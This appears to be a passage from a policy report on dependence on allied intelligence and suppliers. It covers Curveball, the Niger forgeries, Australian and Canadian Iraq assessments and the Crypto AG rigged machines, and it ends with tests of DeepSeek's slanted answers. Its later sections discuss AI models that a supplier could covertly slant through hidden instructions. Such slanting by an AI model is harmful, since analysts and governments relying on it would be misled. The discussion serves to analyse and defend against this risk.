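In December the BND again refused access but allowed the United States to use the information publicly, provided it protected the source. The BND's president also wrote to Tenet. Common Dreams (2011) reported that Joschka Fischer, then the German foreign minister, said the letter set out possible problems with Curveball. Tenet said he never saw the letter and was told only that the Germans had cleared the material for use.

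Drumheller said he then warned Tenet's deputy, John McLaughlin, in person, and raised Curveball with Tenet by phone the night before Powell's speech. McLaughlin did not remember the meeting, and Tenet said they had not discussed Curveball by phone. Two colleagues recalled Drumheller telling them about the McLaughlin meeting around that time, which supports his account but does not prove it. The WMD Commission was confident that McLaughlin had heard of some doubts, but could not establish how much detail he had received.

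On 27 January 2003, the CIA's station in Germany warned headquarters in writing that the BND had not been able to verify the reporting and that the source was "problematical". It advised headquarters to think very seriously before using such information on a subject this important.

Most of the other written warnings were milder. The operations officer who had argued against relying on Curveball wrote in an email that the source might have been "embellishing, a bit". A summary of the December meeting listed the reasons for believing Curveball first and mentioned only near the end that the Germans might be downgrading their opinion of him. The WMD Commission noticed that officials softened their criticism as they put it in writing and passed it upwards. Powell spent days at CIA headquarters removing doubtful claims from his speech, but the commission found no evidence that anyone there told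 him about the doubts over Curveball.

None of this suggests that Germany was trying to deceive the United States. Fischer wrote that his government sent everything it had, with a warning that it had not verified the information. UPI (2011) quoted him as saying that it wanted neither to withhold relevant intelligence nor to help anyone exploit unproven material to justify a war. The BND also had an ordinary reason to refuse access, since intelligence services guard their informants closely. A former CIA operations officer said his own agency would never have let the Germans see one of its informants.

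The BND made the problem worse by continuing to back the reporting officially while at least some of its officers had serious doubts. But there is no evidence that it was attempting covert influence. The American agencies were badly misled by an ally that meant them no harm, because they depended on reporting they could not verify.

### How the story collapsed

UN inspectors searched Curveball's former workplace, Djerf al Nadaf, on 8 February 2003, three days after Powell's speech. Curveball had said that trucks entered and left a warehouse there from either end, but the inspectors found no garage doors, and a solid wall about six feet high surrounded most of the building. Samples from inside showed no trace of biological agents. On 7 March, two weeks before the invasion began, the chief inspector told the Security Council that searches had found no evidence of mobile plants.

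After the invasion, a CIA-led team found Curveball's personnel file. His employer had dismissed him in 1995, the year he claimed the weapons work had begun. Travel records later showed he was outside Iraq at the time of the alleged accident. The CIA analyst who led the inquiry had championed Curveball before the war, but now argued that Curveball was a liar. The analyst's office director accused him of "making waves", and the analyst had to leave WINPAC.

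In March 2004 the BND finally let the CIA question Curveball. A German-speaking officer showed him satellite images and asked about the contradictions in his story. Curveball mumbled, suggested that someone had doctored a picture, and eventually stopped answering. According to a declassified CIA memo, three days of questioning showed that his reporting on events after 1995 was unreliable. The CIA could not rule out that someone had coached him. The WMD Commission later reported that investigators had found no evidence that the Iraqi National Congress or any other organisation had directed him, and the CIA thought he had probably lied to get asylum.

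The CIA withdrew Curveball's reports in May 2004. Tracing them all had taken more than a month, and correcting the assessments that relied on them was even harder because the agencies had no electronic record of which sources each assessment had used. An agency that lets an AI model draft assessments would need such a record too, in case it later finds that the model has misread or slanted a report.

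### Sourcing, assumptions and pressure

The WMD Commission blamed poor sourcing and poor analysis for the errors about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. The CIA had only a handful of Iraqi informants in 2001, and after 1998 none of its own informants in Iraq reported on these weapons. But the commission thought the main problem was that analysts were so convinced Iraq had the weapons that they accepted one unvetted man's word as sufficient evidence. It thought better managers would not have solved this.

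The belief was reasonable at first, because Saddam Hussein had used chemical weapons and American analysts had underestimated his programmes before 1991. But it became almost impossible to disprove, because analysts treated missing evidence as a sign that Iraq was hiding something. When satellite images showed a wall across the route that Curveball's trucks supposedly took, analysts suggested that Iraq might have put up a temporary structure to fool them.

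The commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed any analyst's judgement. All the analysts it interviewed denied that it had, and the CIA's ombudsman had reached the same conclusion. This is good evidence that nobody ordered the analysts to reach a particular answer, but weaker evidence that politics had no effect, because it comes mostly from the analysts themselves, who did not testify under oath and may not have recognised subtler influences.

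The commission did accept that the prospect of war had discouraged doubt. An intelligence analyst at the Department of Energy told it that his department "didn't want to come out before the war" and deny that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The day before Powell's speech, a CIA official told the American who had met Curveball that the war would happen whatever Curveball had said. The official later told Senate investigators that he was only expressing his own opinion. WINPAC analysts also said that their managers delayed retracting Curveball's claims after the war partly because they worried how a retraction would look to the CIA's leaders and to officials "downtown".

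Conformity extended beyond the work on Iraq. In an April 2004 survey, 17% of WINPAC analysts said some managers made it difficult to publish opposing views, compared with 23% across the CIA's analytical directorate.

### The Niger uranium reports

A second claim about Iraq shows how reports with a single origin can seem to come from several. Between October 2001 and March 2002, one foreign service gave the CIA three reports that Niger had agreed to sell uranium to Iraq. One contained what the service described as the verbatim text of the agreement, and its detail impressed analysts at the CIA and the DIA. The State Department's analysts remained doubtful because a French-led consortium controlled Niger's uranium industry.

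More apparent confirmation followed. In September 2002 the British government published its own claim that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa. In October an Italian journalist gave the American embassy in Rome documents about the supposed sale. In November a French official said that France also believed Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger. President Bush repeated the British claim in his State of the Union address on 28 January 2003.

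The CIA eventually concluded that the foreign service's original reports were based on the documents, which were forgeries. The three reports and the set of documents were therefore one piece of false evidence. The allied statements were harder to assess. The Butler Review later judged the British one well founded because it rested on other intelligence, but American officials could not readily tell from a public claim how independent it was. In early February 2003, after the President's speech, the CIA asked a foreign service whether its information on Niger had come from another service. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee, the service replied that the information was of "national origin", and the CIA had to take that answer on trust.

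Simple checks could have exposed the forgery much earlier. The foreign service's reporting gave 7 July 2000 as a Wednesday, when it was a Friday, so anyone who checked the date would have had reason to question the reporting by March 2002. A State Department analyst became suspicious of the documents as soon as he received them in October, because an accompanying paper with the same stamp described a military campaign involving Iraq and Iran. The CIA's copies sat in a vault, and its weapons analysts did not ask for their own until January 2003. The International Atomic Energy Agency received the documents in February and told the Security Council on 7 March that they were forged. The CIA agreed four days later, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*.

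### Which checks were possible, and when

In Curveball's case, some checks required German cooperation or a visit to Iraq, but others required only material that the American agencies already had.

| Check | When it was possible | What it showed or could have shown |
|---|---|---|
| Read the interview transcripts | From 2000, had the BND agreed | What he had seen himself and what he had only heard |
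| Compare his description of the site with satellite images | By 2001 | A wall across the trucks' supposed route |
| Recall the known fabricator's report | May 2002 | One supporting source fewer |
| Count the reports by origin | Before the October 2002 estimate | About 100 from Curveball and one each from three others |
| Inspect the site | February 2003 | No suitable doors, a solid wall and no trace of agents |
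| Check his employment and travel records | After the invasion | Dismissal in 1995 and absence during the alleged accident |
| Confront him with the contradictions | From 2001 for the BND, March 2004 for the CIA | No explanation for the wall |

The satellite comparison, the recall and the count were all possible before the estimate and needed no German permission. Together they would have made "high confidence" very hard to defend, although they would not have proved that Curveball was lying.

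Two foreign services made the satellite comparison in 2001 and noted the contradiction. American analysts knew about it and set it aside because the rest of the story seemed plausible. Such a check is useful only if analysts decide beforehand what result would change their minds. Otherwise, an agency testing a foreign AI model could likewise explain away each slanted answer as a quirk of wording.

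An agency using AI may have better access to the original material than the American analysts had. If a model summarises the agency's own intercepts badly, a linguist can check the summary against the originals. The American analysts had no original transcripts of Curveball's interviews, so they could not tell which errors were his and which came from translation and summary.

The WMD Commission thought the CIA's leaders should have pressed harder for access, even if doing so significantly damaged their relations with the BND. If the Germans had still refused, the agencies could have told Congress and Powell that the case for mobile plants depended on a man no American had been able to question.

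## How Australia and Canada judged Iraq from allied reports

Australia and Canada judged Iraq's weapons largely from American and British reporting received through the Five Eyes arrangement. Analysts in both countries were still more cautious than those in Washington and London, and the Canadians seem to have come closest to what investigators found after the invasion. Their experience is a test of whether a government that relies on intelligence collected by its allies can protect itself by doing its own analysis.

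### What Australia received

*Intelligence on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction* (2003, made public in March 2004), an inquiry report by Australia's Parliamentary Joint Committee on ASIO, ASIS and DSD, gives the fullest figures. In the chapter *The Independence of the Assessments*, the committee reported that partner agencies supplied about 97% of Australia's intelligence on Iraq.

Between September 2002 and the invasion in March 2003, Australian agencies received ten times as many reports as in the first eight months of 2002. Few came from "tested" sources, meaning people whose earlier reporting analysts had found reliable. The tested share rose from 11% to 22%, but the committee could not tell how many people had supplied those reports. Other sources included members of Iraqi opposition groups, who might have wanted to influence the governments reading their claims. The Australian agencies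 generally accepted the supplying country's own rating of its sources.

Two agencies assessed this material. The Office of National Assessments (ONA) advised the prime minister and other ministers, while the Defence Intelligence Organisation (DIO) mainly supported the armed forces. Philip Flood, a former diplomat who led a second inquiry, compared their staffing in his *Report of the Inquiry into Australian Intelligence Agencies* (2004). ONA had one or two weapons analysts working on Iraq, none with a technical background in such weapons, and two Middle East analysts. DIO had six to ten weapons analysts, all with some technical training or experience. Several had worked with UNSCOM, the UN body that inspected Iraq's weapons from 1991 to 1998.

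### How the two Australian agencies diverged

In July 2002 ONA and DIO jointly reported that Iraq probably had small stocks of chemical and biological agents and that the evidence of a nuclear programme was "patchy and inconclusive". ONA later became much more certain. The committee's chapter *The Assessments of the Australian Intelligence Community* quotes ONA's report of 31 January 2003, which concluded that Saddam Hussein "must have WMD". A week later, ONA treated Colin Powell's speech to the UN Security Council as confirmation, reasoning that Iraq's concealment was "otherwise inexplicable". The speech relied partly on Curveball, so ONA was treating an ally's mistake as new evidence.

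DIO had the same information but did not draw this conclusion. On 31 December 2002 it reported no known chemical weapons production, and no known biological weapons production since 1991. On 10 March 2003 it said that trailers or rail cars containing production equipment, and evidence that someone had used biological agents, would confirm that Iraq had mobile biological plants, but nobody had found either.

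The two inquiries disagree about when and why ONA's view hardened. The committee dated the change to 13 September 2002, when ONA issued an unclassified compilation for ministers to use in speeches. The day before, ONA had seen "no firm evidence" of new chemical or biological weapons production, but the compilation described Iraq as "highly likely" to have such weapons. The committee suspected that ONA had responded, at least unconsciously, to what a former head of the defence department called "policy running strong". Flood dated the main split to late January 2003 and found no evidence of political influence.

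Flood's date is better supported because he examined large volumes of raw and finished intelligence, while the committee saw only extracts, including passages from 14 of at least 189 DIO assessments. The two September statements are also compatible, since Iraq could have kept old weapons without making new ones. Flood's finding about politics is less well supported because it depends partly on what the people involved told him. *Revisiting the Flood report on the anniversary of the Iraq War* (The Strategist, 2023) also mentions that he had once run ONA.

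Flood judged that Australian assessments were generally more cautious and closer to the facts than American and British ones. But both agencies wrongly thought Iraq probably still had some weapons, and he found little sign that anyone had systematically challenged their starting assumptions. Foreign reports made those assumptions harder to challenge because they usually described their sources in a few standard phrases.

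The claim that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa shows how easily a recipient can miss disagreement among a supplier's agencies. In September 2002 ONA noted that it had not seen the intelligence behind the claim, but by December it was referring to Iraq's "apparent effort" to buy uranium. According to the committee's chapter *The Accuracy of the Assessments*, the Australian agencies said they learned of the disagreement among American agencies only when they received the full American estimate on 22 January 2003. Neither Australian agency told ministers about the dispute. ONA explained that it had taken the CIA's view to be the mainstream one and therefore well founded.

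The agencies also made little use of evidence from sources other than the two allies. UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites in four months. On 7 March 2003 the International Atomic Energy Agency told the Security Council that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. Yet four days later, ONA wrote that American and UN assessments contradicted Iraq's claim to have no banned weapons. SIPRI's *Twenty years ago in Iraq, ignoring the expert weapons inspectors* criticises officials in Washington and London for the same neglect, and notes that the inspectors included American nuclear experts. The inspectors reported publicly to the Security Council, so a small state could have used their findings without asking an ally.

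### What Canada concluded

Canada's main office for assessing foreign intelligence was the Intelligence Assessment Secretariat (IAS), a small unit in the department that serves the prime minister and cabinet. Alan Barnes, who ran its Middle East and Africa division, explained its conclusions in the NATO Association of Canada's *An Intelligence Success* and in a longer academic study, which CKOM reported on in 2020. At the end of August 2002, the IAS led an assessment that gave the collective view of Canada's intelligence agencies.

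| Question | ONA | DIO | Canada, August 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing chemical weapons or agents | "Highly likely" in September 2002; "must have WMD" by January 2003 | Probably a limited stockpile, of uncertain use | Very small quantities at most, probably unusable |
| New chemical production | No firm evidence, but almost certainly expanding its capacity | None known | No convincing signs |
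| Biological weapons | Highly likely; mobile facilities in use by December 2002 | Agents retained, but no specific evidence of new production | Hardest to judge; a smallpox threat unproven but possible |
| Nuclear weapons | Highly unlikely to have any; a basic one possible in 4–6 years | None; a crude one by 2006–08 at worst | No convincing sign of a revived programme |

After the invasion, investigators found only a small number of abandoned chemical munitions from before 1991.

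The Canadians had two reasons for rejecting the American case that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. They did not trust the evidence, and they thought too much was missing. A serious programme would have needed far more kinds of equipment and raw material than the scattered items the Americans cited, and Iraq would have struggled to hide them all. An analyst needs technical knowledge to make this argument, but no secret source in Baghdad. IAS and CSIS analysts also doubted the evidence linking Iraq to al-Qaida. (CSIS is Canada's security intelligence service.)

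Barnes attributes much of the difference to assumptions. Many American analysts took missing evidence as a sign of concealment. IAS analysts thought Saddam still wanted such weapons in the long run but might have suspended the work, so they could accept that a lack of evidence might mean a lack of weapons.

Australian analysts could have reasoned the same way. The parliamentary committee later listed other reasons Saddam might have obstructed inspectors even if he had nothing to hide, such as national pride, poor records, or a wish to keep hostile neighbours guessing. It saw few Australian assessments that considered whether Iraq might have no large stocks left.

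Canadian leaders noticed they were reading much the same reports as their allies. Claude Laverdure, who advised Prime Minister Jean Chrétien on foreign policy, recalled a meeting where Tony Blair kept asking why Chrétien couldn't see the threat when "we get the same reports". Chrétien replied that he did not see it.

### Other explanations for Canada's success

Barnes is well informed, but he is partly judging his own work, since he was lead drafter of 21 of the IAS's Iraq assessments and supervised 20 others. He also interviewed 11 managers and analysts who had worked on the subject, but people who turned out to be right may remember their doubts as firmer than they were. Much of the written record is still secret, though some evidence does not depend on memory. In early March 2003, before the invasion, Canada's defence department issued an internal assessment titled "Iraq: No Smoke, No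 Gun", which judged that searchers were unlikely to find weapons of mass destruction.

The Canadian Foreign Intelligence History Project's *The Role of Intelligence in Decisions on the CF-105 Program* uses archival records to document an older case, in which Canadian and American analysts disagreed about Soviet bombers in the late 1950s. The Canadians thought missiles would soon be the main danger, and their view significantly influenced the 1959 decision to cancel the Avro Arrow, a Canadian fighter aircraft. Barnes co-leads this project too, but other historians can check the records.

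Politics is a stronger rival explanation. Barnes thinks the most notable difference was that Canadian ministers did not press analysts for a particular answer or use their assessments to win public support. He argues that political pressure in Washington made analytical mistakes worse and harder to correct. Canadian analysts may also have found it easier to doubt the case for war because their government had not committed itself to war.

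But domestic politics cannot explain everything, because agencies serving the same government disagreed. ONA and DIO reached different conclusions in Australia, and in Canada CSIS tended to support Washington's claims about Iraq's weapons. Barnes suspects that CSIS was uncomfortable contradicting a close operational partner. It withdrew one report, about Saddam's apparent eagerness to acquire nuclear weapons, after the IAS raised concerns. By then it had shared the report with the United States, which gained the false impression that Canada's agencies agreed with it.

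The pressure Barnes describes came from Canadian officials who wanted the IAS to move closer to the American view. They feared that disagreement would endanger the flow of intelligence, and asked why anyone should believe a tiny office over the entire American intelligence community. Their fear was reasonable, since for several months after Canada declined to join the invasion, the United States sent Ottawa substantially less intelligence on Iraq. The IAS had marked its Iraq assessments "Canadian Eyes Only" to avoid uncomfortable disagreements with the Americans.

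Differences in access to intelligence are a less convincing explanation. Flood found that Australia used similar material to the United States and Britain, though not all of it, and Barnes says the Five Eyes countries worked largely from the same information. Canada may have done better because it missed some persuasive but false reports. But ONA and DIO had access to the same intelligence, so access cannot explain why they disagreed.

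Expertise probably helped. Canadian defence analysts, like several of DIO's, had taken part in the earlier UN inspections, and they had followed the intelligence on Iraq for a decade. DIO also had four liaison officers in Washington, while ONA had one. The parliamentary committee thought DIO's awareness of quarrels between American agencies might have kept it sceptical. But expertise was not enough, since the American agencies had far more of it.

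DIO's caution served Australia less well on terrorism in South-East Asia. After Singapore arrested suspected members of Jemaah Islamiyah, a regional militant network, in December 2001, ONA quickly recognised the danger and consistently warned that it was high. DIO continued to judge that regional militants probably could not carry out a mass-casualty attack without outside help. In October 2002 the network bombed Bali. Flood found no specific warning of the attack that any Australian agency had missed, but he concluded that DIO had underestimated the threat. An agency that is slow to believe in threats will do well when a threat turns out to be absent, as in Iraq, but will tend to underestimate real ones. Independent analysis therefore does not guarantee accuracy, and a government can benefit from having two agencies that make different mistakes.

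Good analysis also does not ensure that a government will follow it. Sayle (2010) argues in *But he has nothing on at all!* that Chrétien decided early to require UN support for an invasion, and that intelligence only reinforced his initial reaction. Barnes gives the assessments more weight, because Laverdure drew on them to brief the prime minister. The timing fits either account, since the IAS completed its main assessment in late August 2002 and Chrétien told President Bush on 9 September that Canada would need Security Council approval. Australia joined the invasion even though its agencies were more cautious than America's. Heazle, an international relations scholar writing for the Lowy Institute, considers the war a failure of policy rather than intelligence.

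The evidence suggests that independent analysts can catch errors in an ally's reporting, especially when they know the subject well and are able to consider that their starting assumption is wrong. However, they cannot recover a report the ally has withheld, and they may still share the ally's assumptions, as ONA did.

### What a foreign AI model would replace

A foreign AI model used to assess intelligence would take over the stage at which Canada disagreed with its allies. If the model treated missing evidence as a sign of concealment, it could repeat the American mistake even when working from an agency's own intercepts, without the supplier altering any reports.

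Agencies short of staff have good reason to use AI at this stage. ONA's few Iraq analysts faced a tenfold increase in reports, and some told Flood they had lacked time to challenge sources. A model could have sorted the reports by origin and suggested innocent explanations for Saddam's behaviour. But if the analysts had relied on a foreign supplier's model for those explanations, they would have depended on foreign sources for part of their scepticism as well as for their reporting.

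Canadian analysts also benefited from talking to their allied counterparts. Barnes found that allied analysts often expressed doubts in private, reached firmer but still qualified conclusions in classified reports, and then saw their governments make unconditional claims in public. Hearing the private doubts made the Canadians more confident in their own assessments. An agency that uses a supplier's model would not ordinarily hear from staff who had argued against how the company trained it.

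A shared model could also remove useful disagreement within a government. *Intelligence Analysis and Policy Making* describes analysis as having far less money and staff than collection and operations, so even a small state can afford some analysts of its own, and perhaps two agencies that check each other. If ONA and DIO had drafted their assessments with the same model, they might have agreed about Iraq, and ministers would have had less reason to suspect that the evidence was weak.

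## Crypto AG, the trusted supplier owned by two intelligence services

From 1970, the Swiss cipher machine maker Crypto AG secretly belonged to the CIA and the BND, the German service that later handled Curveball. It sold many governments machines whose messages the two agencies could read. These customers did not know who was really supplying them, whereas Australia and Canada knew which governments had supplied their reports on Iraq. The BND gave up its share in the early 1990s, and the CIA apparently kept the company until 2018.

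Most of the public evidence comes from two internal histories, one completed by CIA historians in 2004 and the other compiled by German intelligence officials in 2008. Miller (2020) used both in *The intelligence coup of the century*, along with interviews with officials and former employees. The histories reflect the views of people who had run the operation and were proud of it. But the Swiss parliament's oversight delegation for intelligence (GPDel) obtained the CIA history separately and questioned 32 current and former Swiss officials. GPDel accepted the history as authentic in *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), although some of the details about Switzerland were wrong.

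### From a private agreement to ownership

Crypto AG's founder, Boris Hagelin, spent much of the Second World War in the United States, where a factory built about 140,000 of his small, hand-cranked cipher machines for the army. In the early 1950s he developed a better machine that briefly defeated American codebreakers, and officials feared that he would sell it to everyone.

In 1951 Hagelin reached an understanding with William Friedman, a leading American codebreaker and an old friend, to sell his best models only to countries the United States approved and older, weaker ones to the rest. The United States would compensate him for lost sales. In 1960 the CIA paid him $855,000 to renew the commitment, plus $70,000 a year, and began giving the company money for "marketing" to help it win government contracts over its competitors.

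Nobody had tampered with the machines until the 1960s, when the industry moved to electronics and Hagelin needed outside help. In 1967 Crypto AG launched an electronic model, the H-460, whose inner workings the NSA had designed. The Americans did not yet need to own the company to influence its products, so a customer who investigated its ownership that year would have found no intelligence service.

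By then Hagelin was in his seventies, and the French and West German services wanted to buy him out. The NSA saw little need for the United States to do so, because it thought most of his customers could not secure their communications anyway, according to Dobson (2020), in *Operation Rubicon*. The CIA disagreed. It insisted on excluding the French, and in June 1970 it and the BND bought the company together for about $5.75 million. (Dobson dates the purchase to 4 June, and the Crypto Museum, an online museum of cipher machines, to 12 June.)

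A Liechtenstein law firm hid the new owners behind shell companies and bearer shares, which belong to whoever holds the certificate and require no registered name. Only one member of the company's new board knew the CIA was involved. Siemens, the German electronics company, declined to pose as the official owner but advised Crypto AG in return for 5% of its sales.

### What the customers bought

More than 120 countries used Crypto AG's equipment between the 1950s and the 2000s, and Miller names 62 customers. Saudi Arabia was the largest in 1981, followed by Iran, Italy, Indonesia and Iraq. India, Pakistan and the Vatican were also customers. Only 12 of the 62 were European. Dover and Aldrich's *Cryptography and the Global South* describes poorer countries as the main battleground of Cold War espionage, which historians had long presented as a contest between East and West.

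The Soviet Union and China never bought the machines. The Diplomat's *What the Tale of Crypto AG Reveals* (2020) makes the same claim about the whole Soviet bloc, but Miller's list includes Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Romania. GPDel found that Warsaw Pact intelligence services tried to obtain machines through third parties in 1988, though they may have wanted to study them rather than use them.

An electronic cipher machine typically generates a long stream of characters and combines it with the message. The recipient's machine uses the same key to generate the same stream and remove it. An eavesdropper who cannot predict the stream sees only gibberish. Peter Jenks, an NSA analyst, realised that a circuit could produce a stream that looked random but repeated often enough for the agency's computers to find the pattern.

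The weakness in the machines sometimes reduced codebreaking from months to seconds, although the machines did not transmit their keys and the agencies still had to intercept the messages. According to the CIA's account, messages from Crypto AG machines at times made up about 40% of the foreign government traffic that the NSA decoded, and American spies could read 80 to 90% of Iran's communications.

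The machines still worked as customers expected. Messages arrived intact, and an ordinary eavesdropper could not read them. The owners eventually adopted two rules for weakened designs. The flaw had to be "undetectable by usual statistical tests", and if someone found it, the company had to be able to pass it off as an engineer's or a user's mistake.

The company also made at least two versions of each product, a secure one for friendly governments and a weakened one for the rest. The Americans and Germans often argued over which allies should get the secure version. The BND was shocked that the CIA wanted to spy on NATO members such as Spain, Greece, Turkey and Italy. Because the versions differed, a government that tested its own machine thoroughly learned little about anyone else's, and its honest recommendation could have misled another buyer.

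### Engineers who found the weaknesses

Most of the staff did not know who owned the company. Executives often told engineers that the designs came from Siemens, but the engineers kept finding flaws, and managers kept blocking the fixes.

In 1977 the NSA complained that it could suddenly no longer read Syria's diplomatic messages. Peter Frutiger, a Crypto AG engineer, had travelled to Damascus several times to deal with complaints and had apparently fixed the machines without permission. The chief executive, Heinz Wagner, dismissed him. The CIA was furious because it would have preferred to keep him on the payroll and quiet.

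That year a former head of research at Crypto AG told the Swiss federal police that the company was weakening its export machines on German and American orders. GPDel does not name him, but the description fits Frutiger. The police consulted the army's signals office, which recommended testing a suspect machine from abroad but did not get one until 1982. A year later the office reported that it could neither prove nor rule out tampering. The machine's circuitry did not match the user documentation, which could have meant tampering or a badly written manual. The office then concentrated on the security of Switzerland's own machines and had no resources left for the police's question.

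Two of the company's engineers, Mengia Caflisch and Juerg Spoerndli, studied how the machines worked at each step and concluded that they could break one model's cipher by comparing just 100 characters of encrypted text with the original message. Caflisch later designed a cipher that the NSA feared it could not break. The factory had put it into 50 machines before executives noticed. The company sold those machines to banks and returned to the weak design for the rest of the production run.

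Wagner eventually told some of the researchers that Crypto AG "was not entirely free to do what it wanted", which seemed to calm them because they thought he meant German government restrictions. The owners also wanted a scientist whom the engineers would not challenge. In 1979 they recruited Kjell-Ove Widman, a Swedish mathematics professor, who met American and German codebreakers every six weeks and brought their designs back to the company.

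### Customers who suspected and stayed

Argentina suspected in 1982 that its Crypto AG machines had helped Britain in the Falklands War. The suspicion was correct, according to the CIA history. Widman flew to Buenos Aires and said that the NSA had probably broken an outdated speech scrambler, but that Argentina's main machine was "unbreakable". His story was persuasive because it accounted for the leak, and Argentina kept buying from Crypto AG.

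Iran had a stronger clue. After the 1986 bombing of a West Berlin disco, President Reagan announced that Libya's embassy in East Berlin had received orders for the attack and then reported its success to Tripoli. The Iranians knew that Libya used Crypto AG machines. They questioned Hans Bühler, a company salesman, in 1986 and arrested him in 1992. They held him for nine months, but he could not confirm their suspicions because he did not know that the machines were rigged. They released him after the company paid $1 million, which the BND had secretly provided.

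Iran then resumed its purchases "almost immediately", according to the CIA history. The reason is unclear. The Iranians may have taken Bühler's ignorance as a good sign or lacked a better supplier.

Bühler now had his own suspicions and took them to Swiss journalists. The company's new chief executive denied the allegations on television, although he knew they were true. At least six countries, including Argentina, Italy, Saudi Arabia and Egypt, cancelled or suspended their contracts during the controversy. Many others kept using the machines because they never got round to replacing them.

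The Swiss federal police investigated again in 1994. They interviewed Bühler and 20 other people connected with the company, but only two could describe any alleged tampering, and the rest had only heard rumours. The police traced the company's ownership only as far as a Liechtenstein foundation backed by West German money. In 1997 they sent the company, at its request, a letter summarising the inconclusive investigation. A customer who saw such a letter could easily have mistaken the lack of proof for evidence that no tampering had occurred.

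GPDel found that Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had known since autumn 1993 that American and German services owned Crypto AG and that the company exported weak machines. But the service told the police that it had no sign of foreign services behind the company. It wanted to read messages from the weak machines itself, and later obtained technical information about them with American consent. The service did not tell its ministers, and GPDel concluded that the Swiss authorities shared responsibility for the company's activities.

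In 2018 a Swedish entrepreneur, Andreas Linde, bought Crypto AG's international business. He had heard the allegations but considered them "just rumors". He assumed that governments with large contracts had tested the products rigorously and would have stopped buying them if they had found a problem. Some of those governments may have made the same assumption about one another.

### What protected the secret

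Switzerland's neutrality helped Crypto AG's sales. GPDel noted that other countries have little reason to expect a threat from Switzerland, and that this benefits Swiss-based companies abroad. A government that distrusted both Washington and Moscow might have chosen a Swiss supplier for that reason.

Crypto AG was also one of the most reputable firms in its market, according to the University of Warwick's *Operation Rubicon*. Widman's academic standing and the company's links with Siemens made it harder to question. But the owners won some sales by bribing officials and quietly disparaging competitors, and one executive travelled to Riyadh with ten Rolex watches in his luggage.

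Israel, Sweden, Switzerland and Britain either knew about the operation or received intelligence from it. Some of the governments best able to warn Crypto AG's customers therefore had a reason to keep quiet, because they benefited from the intelligence.

The operation probably stayed secret mainly because few customers could check the machines themselves. Nigeria, for example, bought a large shipment and left it in a warehouse, still in its packaging. Even the Swiss army's signals office, which had skilled staff and a suspect machine, could not determine whether the machine was compromised. Caflisch and Spoerndli found weaknesses partly because they worked with the designs every day.

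The Crypto AG machines that Switzerland itself used were secure. GPDel attributed this partly to the government's ability to examine the machines and influence their design, which was possible because the supplier developed and built them in Switzerland. Swiss cryptologists also found and fixed weaknesses in several other types of device. Having a domestic supplier did not guarantee security, since a different Swiss company had sold insecure devices to the federal administration, including its intelligence services.

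GPDel recommended that the government stop buying encryption from foreign suppliers and keep enough experts to assess what it bought from domestic ones. It considered the ability to check ciphers inseparable from the ability to break them. Most of Crypto AG's customers had no domestic encryption industry and no such experts, and developing them would have been expensive.

Expert examination also has limits when it starts late. In March 2020 the Swiss government considered testing the successor companies' machines before allowing their export. Its cybersecurity delegate advised that testing would take a long time and would probably not produce reliable findings. He thought it unrealistic without the army's cryptologists, whom the defence ministry refused to make available.

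### How far the comparison with AI goes

The operation survived changes of technology and management, two police investigations and repeated press reports. Intelligence services can evidently control a supplier for decades without most of its employees knowing. But this is not evidence that any AI company is under such control, and one successful operation does not show how common such operations are.

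Crypto AG was probably not the only compromised maker of encryption. Former officials told Miller that the CIA secretly bought a second company and supported a third. In 2007 GPDel received a Swiss fact sheet stating that many manufacturers built weaknesses into devices for certain customers, and that American and allied intelligence services were behind the practice. A government that stopped buying from Crypto AG could therefore have ended up with another compromised supplier.

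A rigged cipher machine lets outsiders read the advice sent to a leader, whereas a slanted AI model could change that advice when summarising it. During the Camp David peace talks in 1978, the NSA monitored messages between President Sadat of Egypt and his government in Cairo. This gave the Americans an advantage, but Sadat still received the advice his officials had written.

| | Rigged cipher machine | Slanted AI model |
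|---|---|---|
| Harm to the user | Outsiders read its messages | Its analysts misjudge the evidence |
| What the supplier's side must still do | Intercept the messages | Nothing more, if it hosts the model |
| What an expert can look for | A cipher that is easier to break than it should be | A pattern across many answers, often with no agreed correct answer |
| What might expose it | An opponent who acts on a secret | A judgement that turns out wrong, as honest ones often do |

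A slanted model could be harder to detect than a weakened cipher machine. Iran could learn from Reagan's speech that someone was reading Libyan messages, but a mistaken assessment gives no such clue. On the other hand, a government can check for slant by comparing how several companies' models and its own analysts assess the same reports. Crypto AG's customers could not discover the weakness by comparing decrypted messages with the originals, because the machines reproduced them correctly.

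Varying the product by customer would be much easier with AI. Crypto AG had to manufacture different machines, and Caflisch's 50 secure ones remained secure after they left the factory. The supplier of a hosted model needs only to add a hidden instruction, which it can later remove. A buyer therefore also needs to know that the model it tested is the one its analysts are using.

Even a former owner could stop knowing how the machines worked. In September 1993, the CIA agreed to buy out the BND for $17 million and promised to keep sharing the intelligence. Dobson reports that German sources, whose account differs from the CIA's records, said the CIA changed the machines' ciphers after the sale and the BND could no longer read the messages.

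A government that runs an open-weight model on its own computers avoids such changes. But it could still face the same problem as the Swiss signals office, which had the machine itself but could not tell a deliberate weakness from an honest mistake. Researchers have begun to study this problem by altering AI models and asking auditors to find the changes.

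## Tests of Chinese and American models for slant and omission

Outsiders can test an AI model without the supplier's help, because they only need to ask it questions. Many began testing after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a capable open-weight model. Intelligence services, government laboratories and academics have since asked Chinese and American models many thousands of questions, and found slanted or missing answers from both. The Chinese models mostly failed on subjects where the Chinese government has an official position. The American models' answers also changed with the language of the question and the country it named.

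### DeepSeek's answers about Estonia and Ukraine

The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Chinese artificial intelligence distorts perceptions*, a chapter of its 2026 security report, gives examples from the service's tests of DeepSeek on subjects close to its own work. In 2023 Lu Shaye, then China's ambassador to France, said on French television that former Soviet republics had no effective status under international law. When the service asked about this in Chinese or English, DeepSeek often replied that it could not answer. One answer in Chinese claimed that people had misunderstood Lu's remarks, but did not explain what he had said. Western models, which the service does not name, summarised the interview and the Baltic states' reactions.

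Other responses omitted information but were not refusals. Asked whether Estonia's foreign ministry had ever criticised China, DeepSeek described mutually beneficial relations and mentioned no criticism. The English version gave Estonia's reasons for leaving the 16+1, a forum for China and countries in central and eastern Europe, but the Chinese version gave none.

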